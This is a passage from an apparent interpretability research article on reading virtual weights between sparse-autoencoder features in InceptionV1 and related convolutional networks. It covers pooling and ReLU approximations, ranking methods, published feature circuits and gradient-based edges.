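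This second scaling is better for ranking, but the result depends on the choice of images and positions as well as on the weights. Gorton's training samples favoured large activations, and Bozoukov took only the ten largest activation vectors from each image. Averages over such samples would overstate how strongly a feature activates at an ordinary position. It is safer to describe the kernel with the unit-length weights and use the activation scaling only to decide which kernels to look at.

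### One branch or the whole layer

A dictionary can cover one branch of an Inception module or all four. Gorton's main dictionaries cover only the 3×3 branch of mixed3a and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b. This saved computation, and Gorton expected each feature to stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best. Covering a single branch would also make virtual weights simple, since only one set of convolution weights feeds into a downstream feature in the 5×5 branch.

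Gorton later trained a dictionary on all of mixed3b and found that features spread across branches much more than expected. Even the most specialised feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on the 5×5 branch. Others had almost none there, and many seemed to span several branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so branch dictionaries may work better for the curve circuit than for most of the layer. Bozoukov, who trained whole-layer dictionaries from mixed4a to mixed4e, found that features for animal parts in mixed4d typically had 40 to 60% of their weight on the 5×5 branch.

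For a feature that spans several branches, we split its encoder direction into four pieces and add up the results:

$$V_{ij}[\delta] = \sum_{m} \big(e_j^{(m)}\big)^{\top}\,W^{(m)}[\delta]\,d_i$$

where m runs over the branches. The 1×1 branch contributes only to the centre of the kernel, the 3×3 branch to the middle nine entries, and the 5×5 branch to all 25. A sharp peak in the centre could therefore come from the 1×1 branch, and it helps to plot the four contributions separately before interpreting the shape.

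A dictionary trained on one branch causes more problems upstream than downstream. Every branch of mixed3b receives all 256 channels of mixed3a, but the 3×3 branch of mixed3a supplies only 128 of them. Virtual weights from a dictionary on that branch would therefore account for only half of the input channels. Whole-layer dictionaries are better for reading connections, although they take more compute to train.

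### Bottlenecks, pooling and normalisation

The formula for $V_{ij}$ assumes a single convolution between the two dictionaries. InceptionV1 usually has other operations between them as well, and each one requires a decision about how to handle it.

For a 1×1 bottleneck with weight matrix A, followed by a larger convolution B[δ], we can use the expanded weights W[δ] = B[δ]A. This ignores the ReLU after the bottleneck, as it did for neurons. Alternatively, we can stop at the bottleneck and either read the connections to its channels directly or give it its own dictionary. This keeps the ReLU but adds another set of nodes to interpret. Expanded weights seem the more practical starting point, with a check on images where the bottleneck channels are close to zero. *Visualizing Weights* suggests several ways to catch misleading expanded weights, including computing the gradient for a particular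 example and finding the largest gradient that one neuron can have with respect to another. Both also work for features.

Max pooling is harder to replace with a linear step. For the 3×3 pooling branch, the researchers who studied InceptionV1's neurons copied the 1×1 convolution's weight to all nine positions. This gives the right result if only one position is active, but it counts the same value nine times if all nine are equally active. Dividing the weight by nine corrects the second case but makes the result in the first case nine times too small.

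Max pooling is harder to handle for dictionary features than for single neurons, because the network pools each channel separately. Suppose the feature (0.6, 0.8) is active at one position and (1, 0) at the next, both with strength 1. Max pooling produces (1, 0.8), which combines channels from the two positions and equals neither feature. Copying the weights assumes the result is the sum, (1.6, 0.8). The linear approximation is most reliable when a feature is alone in its neighbourhood.

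InceptionV1 also has local response normalisation after its first pooling step and after conv2d2, which divides each channel by a quantity that depends on the activity of nearby channels at the same position. We should account for this operation, because Gorton found that small errors in it in a widely used copy of InceptionV1 significantly changed the network's behaviour. To include it approximately, we can measure a typical divisor for each channel, put the inverses in a diagonal matrix S and use $e_j^{\top}W[\delta]\,S\,d_i$. For a single image, we can instead fix the divisors at their actual values, as *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) did for individual prompts in language models.

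We can often avoid these approximations by training the upstream dictionary on the vectors that the next convolution receives. For the step from conv2d2 to mixed3a, this means training it on activations taken after normalisation and pooling. The step from mixed3a to mixed3b has no normalisation, and pooling affects only one of the four branches, so it is probably the cleanest place among the Inception modules to try virtual weights.

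### How many connections there are

With eightfold dictionaries, mixed3a has 8 × 256 = 2,048 features and mixed3b has 8 × 480 = 3,840. That makes about 7.9 million pairs, each with a 5×5 kernel, or 196.6 million virtual weights in total. Between neurons, there would be 256 × 480 × 25, or about 3.1 million. Using dictionaries multiplies the number of weights by the product of the two expansion factors, here 8 × 8 = 64. The table gives the same calculation for other connections, using the dictionary sizes that Gorton and Bozoukov chose. The third row extends Gorton's eightfold expansion to the whole layers.

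| Connection | Window | Expansion | Neuron weights | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d1 to conv2d2 | 3×3 | 4 and 4 | 0.11 million | 1.8 million |
| mixed3a 3×3 branch to mixed3b 5×5 branch | 5×5 | 8 and 8 | 0.31 million | 19.7 million |
| mixed3a to mixed3b, whole layers | 5×5 | 8 and 8 | 3.1 million | 196.6 million |
| mixed4b to mixed4c, whole layers | 5×5 | 16 and 16 | 6.6 million | 1,678 million |

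The factor of 64 understates the change for whole layers. Many of the 3.1 million neuron weights are zero by construction, because a neuron in the 1×1 branch has one weight per input channel instead of 25. Only about 1.2 million can be nonzero, if we treat pooling as a 3×3 window. A whole-layer feature, however, usually has some weight on the 5×5 branch, so all 25 entries of its kernels can be nonzero.

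Yet mixed3b stores only about 388,000 convolution weights. The 197 million virtual weights are all calculated from these and the two dictionaries, so they contain no further information about the network. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes a similar expansion in a one-layer language model, whose 2.9 million parameters became about 331 million virtual weights when rewritten in terms of tokens, positions and features.

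The virtual weights between mixed3a and mixed3b take up less than a gigabyte at four bytes each, and we can compute just the ones we need. For one downstream feature, we first compute $e_j^{\top}W[\delta]$ at each offset, which gives 25 vectors of 256 numbers. Their dot products with the 2,048 decoder directions give all 51,200 incoming weights. That is too many for a person to look at, and twenty 5×5 kernels would show only about 1% of them.

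### Ranking and displaying the kernels

The simplest method, also used for neurons, is to rank the scaled kernels by their L2 norm and look at the largest. This requires no images if we use only unit-length scaling, but it can rank features highly even if they are never active together with the downstream feature.

Ameisen and colleagues dealt with this in language models by weighting each virtual weight by how often and how strongly the two features are active together. Adapted to a convolution, their target-weighted measure becomes

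$$A_{ij}[\delta] = V_{ij}[\delta]\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f_i(p+\delta)\,f_j(p)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[f_j(p)\big]}$$

where the averages run over images and positions. In their example, a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest raw weights led to unrelated concepts. More of the connections made sense after reweighting. But the measure also gave high ranks to some extremely small virtual weights, so a high rank can come mostly from the activity statistics.

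The measure also handles inhibition badly, which would be a serious problem in InceptionV1. For example, when inhibition cancels an echo in the curve circuit, the mixed3b detector does not activate, so the product $f_i f_j$ is zero and the inhibitory kernel drops out of the ranking. A reasonable remedy is to rank positive kernels by $A_{ij}$ and negative kernels separately, by the virtual weight times the upstream feature's typical activation.

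A more direct measure is a weight's effectiveness, which Turner and colleagues defined as their estimate of how much the output probabilities of their small language model would change without a given virtual weight. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a loss of about 3.3 at the end of training. Removing weights by raw size raised the loss much more at every level of pruning. Effectiveness was quite similar to the co-activation measures, which suggests that those measures, which need less computation, are adequate for a first ranking. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) also tested raw size, co-activation measures and frequency of use against each weight's true effect on the loss, though only in very small artificial networks. All this evidence comes from models without convolutions. A weight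 between mixed3a and mixed3b can affect InceptionV1's output only through seven more modules, so its effectiveness would be harder to estimate.

Choosing a narrow subject first also shortens the list. Ameisen and colleagues kept only features that were active on simple addition problems, and most of the remaining connections were interpretable. For InceptionV1, one could keep only the features that respond to artificial curves and draw the kernels between them in a grid sorted by orientation. If the rules for curve neurons also hold for these features, the arcs of positive weights should turn steadily from one row to the next.

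Small multiples work for a single feature as they do for neurons, but it helps to show near-duplicate features together. In the two-channel example, $e^{\top}W[0]$ is (0.6, 0.8), which equals $d_3$, so the third feature has the largest weight in the centre. The first two also have positive weights there because they overlap with the third. The three kernels look like three independent reasons for the output feature to fire if they are displayed separately.

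The first layer of InceptionV1, conv2d0, needs no upstream dictionary. As with the layer's neurons, we can display $e_j^{\top}W[\delta]$ as a 7×7 colour picture of what a feature responds to, apart from the effect of the ReLU. Dunefsky and colleagues do something similar in GPT-2 by multiplying a feature's encoder direction by the vectors for all input tokens. For one feature, the highest-scoring tokens were fragments of mostly Polish surnames, such as "owsky" and "kowski".

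Once the ranking has produced a few candidates, we can test them by removing a feature and measuring the effect. Bozoukov describes a version that doesn't use weights. It deletes the activation vector most closely related to a feature, finds the vector in the next layer that changes most, and looks up the most similar feature in that layer. But this also deletes every other feature at that position. Subtracting only $f_i d_i$ is cleaner, and Liu and Deng did this in language models. They compared removing a feature whose decoder direction pointed to a coherent group of output tokens with removing a matched feature that had no such group. Removing the feature with the coherent group had a larger effect on the predicted token's score in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. This supports predictions made from decoder directions, but it doesn't test the encoder side.

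Removing a feature from one image also can't replace reading the kernel. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a test in which a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. We can't learn from this test whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the Polish feature can be active without the later one. In a convolutional network, the virtual weights provide candidates for all such inputs and all offsets at once, and we can then limit the removals to the few kernels that matter for the circuit.

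## Which feature circuits have been found in convolutional networks?

Researchers seem to have published only two circuits between dictionary features in a convolutional network. Both are in the later layers of InceptionV1, so we can't compare them with the best-understood neuron circuit, that of the curve detectors in much earlier layers. There is more work on related problems, such as using gradients to link concepts across layers, or reading the kernels between neurons in game-playing networks.

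### Possible nodes in early vision

Gorton's dictionary features, from the five early-vision layers of InceptionV1, are the most carefully described in a convolutional network. The conv2d0 dictionary has twice as many features as the layer has neurons, and the conv2d1 and conv2d2 dictionaries have four times as many. The dictionaries for the chosen branches of mixed3a and mixed3b have eight times as many, which gives 1,024 and 768 features. Training processed 5 billion activation vectors in about 500 passes over the sampled data. Gorton judged features using images from ten levels of activation, because the images that activate a feature most strongly can make it look cleaner than it is.

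Some of the features separate things that a single neuron mixes. Neuron 376 of mixed3b responds to boundaries, more strongly when one side is fur. The dictionary seems to split it into a detector for boundaries in general and a detector for fur boundaries at the same angle. The researchers who first catalogued conv2d1 could not categorise its neuron 44, which Gorton's dictionary divides into features for brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrasts and striped patterns. We want this separation in the nodes of a circuit. With separate kernels for fur boundaries and for boundaries in general, for instance, we could check whether the next layer uses the information about fur.

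The curve features would be the obvious place to start. In Gorton's tests with artificial curves, some features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others filled gaps between them. The published rules for the neuron circuit make a definite prediction about these new features: the arc of positive weights in an incoming kernel should lie at an angle between the arcs of the two neighbouring detectors. But Gorton published no connections between the features, so nobody has tested this. Gorton also calls the work a very early report and offers examples rather than a count, so we don't know what share of the features would make good nodes. (At least one, a detector for two curves at once, may be a failure of the SAE.)

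A second problem is that the main dictionaries for mixed3a and mixed3b each cover only one branch. In Gorton's whole-layer dictionary for mixed3b, even the most specialised feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on the 5×5 branch. A circuit drawn within that branch would therefore lose at least a fifth of every feature's positive weight, and nearly all of it for some features. The loss could be larger, because the measure leaves out negative weights. For a feature spread over several branches, such a circuit could leave out its most important input.

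In preliminary dictionaries for later layers, the features of mixed4e were spread over the branches much like those of mixed3b, but only a small fraction of mixed5b features were strongly concentrated on the 5×5 branch.

### The animal circuit

Bozoukov's whole-layer dictionaries for mixed4a to mixed4e are TopK SAEs that keep 32 features active per activation vector. Each has 16 times as many features as the layer has neurons, or 8,192 for mixed4b. Each training run used about a billion vectors. The short paper, presented at a 2025 workshop on interpretability for vision, is mainly about whether branches specialise in certain kinds of feature. Bozoukov uses the circuit as evidence on that question.

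The circuit has six features in three layers. Two features in mixed4b detect animals facing left and animals facing right. Both connect to one feature in mixed4c. The figure's caption describes this feature as a detector for animal faces, while the main text describes it as a detector for animals near the bottom of the image. It connects to three features in mixed4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dog legs.

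The first half of this is plausible because it resembles the neuron circuit for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. Researchers could read that circuit from its kernels, but Bozoukov gives no kernels or weights for any of the edges. If the two mixed4b features feed a detector that ignores direction, the kernels connecting them to it should be roughly mirror images, which would be easy to check.

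Bozoukov also doesn't say which of the paper's two methods found the circuit. One is the weight formula, and the other is to delete an activation vector and match the vector that changes most in the next layer to a feature. The figure doesn't show which one it was. The formula would have given every edge a sign and a spatial pattern, and the paper reports neither. But the deletion procedure, as described, ends with a single best match, and the mixed4c feature has three matches.

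If the edges come from the deletion procedure, they are weak evidence of a connection. Any of the 32 or so features in the deleted vector could have caused the change downstream. The last step also compares features with the affected vector rather than with the change in it. Suppose we delete a vector on a dog's face, and the vector that changes most in the next layer mainly represents white fur. The procedure would link the face feature to the fur feature even if the fur signal came entirely from other positions and did not change. The edge would then reflect only that faces and fur appear close together in photographs.

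Bozoukov doesn't test whether the circuit is faithful, meaning whether the network behaves as the diagram implies. A simple test would be to subtract the two mixed4b features and measure how much the mixed4c feature weakens. Bozoukov also gives no baseline for how often pairs of features chosen at random, or pairs with small weights, look as sensible as those in the circuit. A baseline is needed because the dictionaries for mixed4b and mixed4c form about 67 million pairs, in a network that uses much of its capacity to tell dog breeds apart, so we should expect some pairs to look like a sensible animal circuit.

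The evidence on branches is also hard to interpret. Bozoukov argues that the circuit connects the 5×5 branches of successive layers, partly because the mixed4c feature has about 40% of its norm on that branch. The branch contains 64 of the layer's 512 channels. If 40% is a share of summed weights, it is more than three times the 12.5% that an even spread would give. If it is a ratio of L2 norms, an even spread would give √(1/8), or about 35%, so 40% is unremarkable. Bozoukov doesn't say which it is. Splitting the virtual weight between two features into its four branch contributions would show more directly whether the circuit connects the 5×5 branches.

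The other published circuit runs from mixed5a to mixed5b. According to Bozoukov, Gorton found it with sparse autoencoders and described it in a 2024 blog post, *Interpretable Features and Circuits in InceptionV1's Mixed5b*. Bozoukov doesn't say what the circuit's features detect or how Gorton connected them, but does say that the dictionary recovered interpretable features from polysemantic neurons in mixed5b. Success there would be important because almost none of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret.

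### Linking concepts without multiplying weights

Several groups have drawn graphs of concepts in convolutional networks without projecting any weights. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, start with a few images of a concept and search for a set of neurons in each layer that process it together. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, start with a single image and trace connections forward from the neurons it activates unusually strongly. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, cut the images of one class into segments, group the segments by their activation vectors, and treat the centre of each group as a concept. The nodes of their graph are these concepts rather than neurons.

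| Method | Node | What an edge measures |
|---|---|---|
| Rajaram and colleagues | neuron | the earlier neuron's activation times the gradient of the later neuron's response, averaged over images |
| Kwon and colleagues | neuron | how much the later neuron's activation falls when the earlier neuron is set to zero |
| Kowal and colleagues | centre of a cluster | the share of the later concept's segments for which a small step towards the earlier concept brings the activation closer to the later one |

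All three methods run the real network, including its ReLUs and pooling, so they avoid the approximations that virtual weights need. Unlike virtual weights, however, their edges hold only for the images they were computed on.

Rajaram and colleagues tried their method on the car circuit in InceptionV1. Using 100 images of cars and choosing five neurons per layer, it recovered all four neurons of the original circuit in mixed4b and mixed4c, along with other neurons that respond to cars. For a stricter test, they built a dataset for which we know which intermediate concepts would be useful to the network. Each image combines two ordinary categories, such as a tabby cat and pajamas, and they fine-tuned InceptionV1 to recognise 20 such combinations. They then cut the connections between the first two layers of the circuit for one concept. When they did this for sports cars, the network could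 still recognise the loafer in an image of a sports car and a loafer, but not the car, so it spread its predictions about equally over all the classes that contain loafers.

The same experiment provides good evidence against using the size of weights to choose nodes, but weaker evidence against using weights to connect nodes chosen for other reasons. When Rajaram and colleagues cut the neurons with the largest weights in each layer, the effect was negligible, much like that of cutting random neurons. Choosing the most active neurons worked better, and their own method worked best by a wide margin. But a neuron with large weights may be unrelated to tabby cats. As described, this weight baseline also differs from the method of the 2020 researchers, who ranked only the weights into a neuron they had already chosen.

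Kwon and colleagues set all the neurons in a circuit to zero and measured the drop in the network's output scores. Averaged over four convolutional networks, the score fell by 8.60, compared with 2.35 for the same number of random neurons and 1.74 for neurons outside the circuit, which supports the choice of nodes. They also removed edges from the last block of ResNet-50 in order of strength, and performance fell as expected. The edges of Rajaram and colleagues did slightly better on this test, so the gradient may be as good a guide to important connections as removing a neuron.

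In a survey of 33 people, more than 90% found the connections identified by Kwon and colleagues appropriate. This doesn't show that most connections in a convolutional network make sense to people, because the method connects two neurons only if they also share an above-average number of the images that activate them most. This condition removes many connections that people would find puzzling, probably including the strong weights from the car neuron to the dog neurons in InceptionV1. The method also sets every negative effect to zero, so it can't represent inhibition, such as the connections that cancel echoes in the curve circuit.

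Kowal and colleagues define an edge between two concepts as the fraction of segments with a positive score. If the earlier concept has no consistent effect on the later one, this fraction should be about 0.5, so they keep only edges that differ significantly from 0.5. In ResNet-50, the average edge was 0.41 in the first of the four layers they examined and 0.92 in the last. The measure ignores the size of the effect, so a concept that slightly helps every segment gets an edge of 1, while one that strongly helps half of them gets 0.5.

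Kowal and colleagues tested the nodes by suppressing randomly chosen concepts for 50 classes, which reduced accuracy faster than suppressing random directions did. Their only evidence for the edges is a correlation between the strength of a concept's paths to a class and the score it produces for that class. They averaged over every path from a concept to the class, so the correlation is weak evidence that any one edge is correct. In one of their examples, for the class "jay" in InceptionV1, two bird concepts in the last module, one of them specific to blue jays, receive input from mixed4c concepts for bird parts, tree branches and background. Nobody seems to have compared such a graph with the virtual weights between the same two layers.

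We could apply these edge measures to dictionary features instead of neurons or clusters, either by calculating the same gradient between two features or by subtracting one feature and measuring the drop in another. This would be a useful check on virtual weights, because a large weight with no measurable effect on any image is probably not part of a circuit.

### Other convolutional networks

Most recent work that applies SAEs to other convolutional networks covers a single layer. *SALVE* (2025) trains one on the output of the last pooling step of ResNet-18, and *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* trains one on the last stage of a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. With only one dictionary, there can be no circuit between features. ResNet-18 is still a simple first case for reading weights, because only one linear step separates the pooled output from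 the class scores. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the classifier's weights gives the feature's exact effect on each class score. *SALVE* instead ranks features for a class by their average activation on images of that class.

Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025), in *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, extract the connections that matter for each output category in networks such as AlexNet, also without a dictionary. Feature circuits through many layers have been found in vision transformers, which are image models but not convolutional networks. For example, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* traces how CLIP, a model that matches images with text, recognises a mobile phone. The features go from a uniform blue surface to a keypad, then to devices with buttons and devices for communication.

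Reading kernels directly has worked best in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a convolutional network that applies its three 32-channel layers repeatedly before each move. They labeled 75 of the 96 channels. In many of these, a high activation at a square means that a box there will later move in a particular direction, so the channels together contain a plan.

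The network builds the plan with the 3×3 kernels between these channels. A kernel from a "right" channel to itself extends a path by one square along the direction of movement. Some kernels extend paths forward from a box, and others extend them backward from a target. Kernels that connect channels for different directions allow turns, but their weights are smaller, so the path usually goes straight until something blocks it. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same kernels pass these back along the path, which erases its last few steps and allows another path to form.

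Taufeeque and colleagues tested both the nodes and the weights. Clearing the stored values of the 59 channels that hold the plan reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Part of the difference comes from clearing more channels, but clearing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. They then multiplied the path-extending kernels by 1.4, reasoning that stronger kernels would keep longer paths stable. The network, which had trained only on 10×10 boards, could then solve a 40×40 level. The feature circuits in InceptionV1 lack this kind of test, which uses an interpretation of the weights to predict the effect of changing them.

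The Sokoban network was probably an easier case than InceptionV1. Most of its channels have one clear meaning, so the researchers didn't need a dictionary. The two convolutions that process the board image have no nonlinearity between them, so multiplying them with the weights that read their output gives 9×9 kernels that are exact except at the edges. The published kernels are averages, and many individual kernels have the expected pattern shifted by a square or with an extra square or two. The same patterns appeared in four other networks trained from different starting points.

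The closest relative of virtual weights in a convolutional network comes from another game. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, trained a network to find a piece of cheese in a maze. They replaced each convolution and its ReLU with two convolutions whose outputs the network multiplies together. For any direction u over the output channels, the layer's output along u is then exactly

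$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,(f_i\cdot x)^2$$

where x is the window of input activations as one long vector, and the filters $f_i$ and their strengths $\lambda_i$ come from the weights alone. The direction u doesn't have to be a neuron. Oozeer and colleagues took it from a probe, a linear classifier that they trained on 4,000 mazes to detect whether the cheese was at one particular position. The strongest positive and negative filters for the probe's main direction together acted as a cheese detector.

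We could use a dictionary feature's encoder direction as u in the same way, but Oozeer and colleagues didn't try this. Their direction accounts for only 30% of the variance in the probe's weights, and they needed 16 directions to reach 90%. They found that keeping two filters per output channel restored the network's full performance in the maze, as it would in any network of this design. Each channel multiplies just two filters together, and we can always write such a product as a difference of two squares, so keeping two filters per channel preserves the whole layer.

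## What happens when a nonlinearity sits between the two dictionaries?

A virtual weight describes a convolution exactly, but InceptionV1 also has ReLUs and max pooling between two dictionaries, which Szegedy and colleagues built into every module. Because of these steps, a feature can strongly activate a later feature despite a virtual weight of zero, or have no effect on it despite a large one. Remedies range from measuring the network's gradient on one image to training a different kind of network.

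### What lies between two mixed layers

The table lists what happens between a dictionary on mixed3a and a dictionary on mixed3b.

| Branch of mixed3b | Steps between the dictionaries | ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 1×1 convolution, ReLU | 1 |
| 3×3 | 1×1 bottleneck, ReLU, 3×3 convolution, ReLU | 2 |
| 5×5 | 1×1 bottleneck, ReLU, 5×5 convolution, ReLU | 2 |
| Pooling | 3×3 max pooling, 1×1 convolution, ReLU | 1 |

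The steps are the same for the other neighbouring modules, except that an extra max pooling step halves the grid between mixed3b and mixed4a and between mixed4e and mixed5a. The two published feature circuits run from mixed4b to mixed4d and from mixed5a to mixed5b, so neither crosses either pooling step.

The last ReLU in each branch causes little trouble when the downstream node is a neuron. In the 1×1 branch, for example, a neuron sums its weighted inputs and then applies the ReLU. The ReLU can set the sum to zero, but it doesn't change how the inputs compare with one another, so we can still rank them by their weights.

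A dictionary feature comes after this step. Its encoder direction combines the outputs of many neurons, and each output has already passed through its own ReLU. A ReLU acts like a gate that is open when its input is positive and closed otherwise. Some of these gates may be open while others are closed, and which ones are open can vary between images. The virtual weights add up to $e_j\cdot h(p)$, which is computed as if every gate were open.

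A feature in a whole-layer dictionary on mixed3b can draw on 480 neurons, and so on 480 gates. The earlier bottleneck layers add another 1,952 gates, from nine positions with 128 channels each in the 3×3 branch and 25 positions with 32 channels each in the 5×5 branch. Neuron circuits that used expanded weights also skipped the bottleneck gates, so the new problem is the 480 gates at the end.

### An example with two neurons

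Suppose a downstream feature reads two neurons with weights (0.5, 0.5). Upstream feature A changes the neurons' inputs by (+1, −1), and upstream feature B changes them by (−1, +1). The virtual weight from A is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, and the virtual weight from B is also 0, so we would conclude that neither feature is connected to the downstream one.

| Active features | Inputs to the neurons | Outputs after the ReLU | Value the downstream feature reads |
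|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| B | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.5 |
| A and B | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Either feature alone produces 0.5, and the two together produce 0. If A has strength a and B has strength b, the downstream feature's activation is 0.5 × |a − b|. No fixed pair of weights can reproduce this, because the effect of adding B depends on whether A is already active.

The virtual weights would be correct if the gates stayed open. Suppose other features add 2 to each neuron's input. Feature A then changes the inputs from (2, 2) to (3, 1), and the downstream feature's value is 2 in both cases. If other features instead subtract 2 from each input, both gates stay closed, and a feature that adds 1 to both inputs would have no effect even though its virtual weight is 1.

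Some dictionary features should therefore be safer than others. A feature that lies almost entirely on one neuron depends on one gate, as that neuron does. A feature spread over several neurons is also fairly safe if they switch on and off together. This may be true of the curve features that Gorton found to fill the gaps between known curve neurons. A curve whose angle falls between the preferred angles of two detectors excites both, so both gates would be open when such a feature is active. Features built from neurons that respond to opposite things are riskier.

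### Boundary detectors

InceptionV1 contains a real case of this cancellation. The neuron mixed3b 345 detects boundaries between fine texture and a smooth area, whichever side the texture is on. It does this using high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a, some of which respond when the texture is on one side and some when it is on the other. A conv2d2 neuron that responds to fine texture, such as conv2d2 89, excites a high-low frequency detector at some offsets and inhibits the detector for the opposite arrangement at the same offsets.

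*Visualizing Weights* shows that if we multiply out the weights from conv2d2 to mixed3b and ignore the ReLUs in mixed3a, conv2d2 89 appears to have almost no influence on the boundary detector, because the excitatory and inhibitory paths cancel. In the actual network, it influences the detector strongly, positively in some images and negatively in others.

The two-neuron example is a simplified version of this circuit. We can take the two neurons to be high-low frequency detectors that face opposite ways, feature A to be fine texture on the left, and feature B to be fine texture on the right. The downstream feature fires when only one side has fine texture, because that is a boundary, but not when both sides do, because that is a uniform surface. The ReLUs let the circuit detect a difference in either direction, so leaving them out removes the function we want to explain.

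Factoring the weights doesn't solve the problem. According to *Visualizing Weights*, a basic factorisation of a boundary detector's weights puts the high-low frequency detectors for both directions into one group. A dictionary on mixed3a might do better by keeping the two directions as separate features, since each connection would then have a clear sign. But if that dictionary also contained a feature for boundaries facing either way, the same cancellation would occur between conv2d2 and mixed3a.

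### Gradient edges

The most direct remedy is to record which gates are open on a particular image. Let $D(p)$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron whose gate is open at position p and a 0 for every other neuron. The edge between two features is then

$$G_{ij}[\delta](p) = e_j^{\top}\,D(p)\,W[\delta]\,d_i$$

This is the gradient of the value that downstream feature j reads at p with respect to the activation of upstream feature i at p + δ. For a branch with a bottleneck A followed by a larger convolution B, there are two sets of gates:

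$$G_{ij}[\delta](p) = e_j^{\top}\,D_{\mathrm{out}}(p)\,B[\delta]\,D_{\mathrm{mid}}(p+\delta)\,A\,d_i$$

Max pooling works in much the same way. For each channel, the gradient passes only through the position that had the largest value. We therefore replace the bottleneck gates with a matrix that selects the channels whose largest value was at offset δ.

With these edges, the contributions add up exactly to the downstream feature's input on that image, apart from constants and reconstruction error. However, each edge now holds only for one image and one position. A convolution applies the same kernel everywhere, but its gradient edges can differ at each of the 784 positions of mixed3b.

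An edge can even change sign depending on which other features are active. In the two-neuron example, suppose A has strength 1 and B has strength 0.8. The neurons receive (0.2, −0.2), so only the first gate is open. The edge from A is 0.5 and the edge from B is −0.5, which gives the correct total of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1. But when B is active alone, its edge is +0.5.

A gradient edge can also mispredict the effect of removing a feature. In the same case, removing A closes the first gate and opens the second, which raises the value from 0.1 to 0.4. The edge from A predicts a drop of 0.5, to −0.4. The gradient describes the effect of small changes that leave all the gates as they are, and removing a feature is often a large change.

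Dunefsky and colleagues object both to gradient edges and to removing features one input at a time, because neither method covers inputs we haven't tried. Gradients can also be slow to compute at a large scale. Kowal and colleagues, who also use gradients to find edges between image concepts, needed about 15 minutes on one GPU for a graph of four layers and 36 hours for a graph of every layer.

### Averaging over images

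We can recover some generality by averaging gradient edges over many images. With a single ReLU, only D(p) varies in the edge, so the average replaces each gate with the fraction of positions where it is open.

A plain average isn't enough for the two-neuron example. If A alone and B alone are equally common, each gate is open half the time. The average edge from A is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × (−1), which is zero again. We need to average only over the cases in which the upstream feature is active:

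$$\bar G_{ij}[\delta] = e_j^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\pi^{(i,\delta)}\big)\,W[\delta]\,d_i$$

Here $\pi^{(i,\delta)}$ holds, for each neuron, the fraction of positions p at which its gate is open, among those where feature i is active at p + δ. If A is active alone 90% of the time and with a stronger B the other 10%, the fractions are 0.9 and 0.1. The edge from A becomes 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4, which is a reasonable summary of A's usual effect.

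This seems the easiest correction to try on InceptionV1. It keeps the network's own weights and uses images only to estimate how often the gates are open. From mixed3a to mixed3b, we would have to estimate about 24.6 million fractions, one for each combination of 2,048 upstream features, 25 offsets and 480 neurons. In branches with a bottleneck, we would have to average the whole product of weights and gates, because multiplying the separate averages of the two sets of gates would be wrong if they tend to open in the same images.

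An average still hides the differences between cases. For example, texture on the left and texture on the right affect a boundary detector through different neurons. *Visualizing Weights* suggests factoring the gradients from many examples to find the main cases, but leaves this to a future article. It also suggests computing the largest gradient one neuron can have with respect to another, which would at least reveal a connection that the expanded weights miss. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that averaging also hides how important a connection was on any single input.

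### Gradient edges in a vision transformer

Among published circuits that use dictionary features, the closest to the InceptionV1 curve circuit is in a vision transformer. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes TopK SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of three vision transformers: a classifier called ViT, DINOv2 (trained on images without labels), and CLIP. Its "residual replacement model" is a graph of these SAE features, with a node for the reconstruction error at each layer.

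The edges of this graph come from gradients on individual images. Between an upstream feature with activation u and a downstream feature with activation d, the importance is

$$I(u\to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u')$$

where u′ is the median activation of the upstream feature over the dataset, and m is the score of the class of interest minus the average score of all classes. An edge is therefore strong only if the downstream feature also affects that class. To study how the model computes a particular feature, the researchers use that feature's activation as m instead.

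The paper does this for a feature in layer 3 that responds to the upper half of a curve. Colour-contrast features in layer 0 lead to a line detector in layer 1, which leads to a curve detector in layer 2. Curve and line detectors then combine to activate the feature in layer 3. The paper calls this mechanistically similar to the circuits in InceptionV1, but the edges support only part of that comparison. Averaging each feature's activation over all patches of the image made the computation about 200 times faster, but it left the edges with no spatial pattern. They can't show that line pieces lie end to end, or that opposite curves inhibit each other along an arc, which were the main findings from the kernels in InceptionV1.

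Tests of whole circuits are more informative about gradients. They measure faithfulness, the share of the full model's class score that a circuit recovers on its own, relative to an empty circuit. The researchers averaged faithfulness over circuits of different sizes, using 1,500 images.

| How the features were selected | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
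| Total importance, ordinary gradients | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Edges to features already selected, ordinary gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
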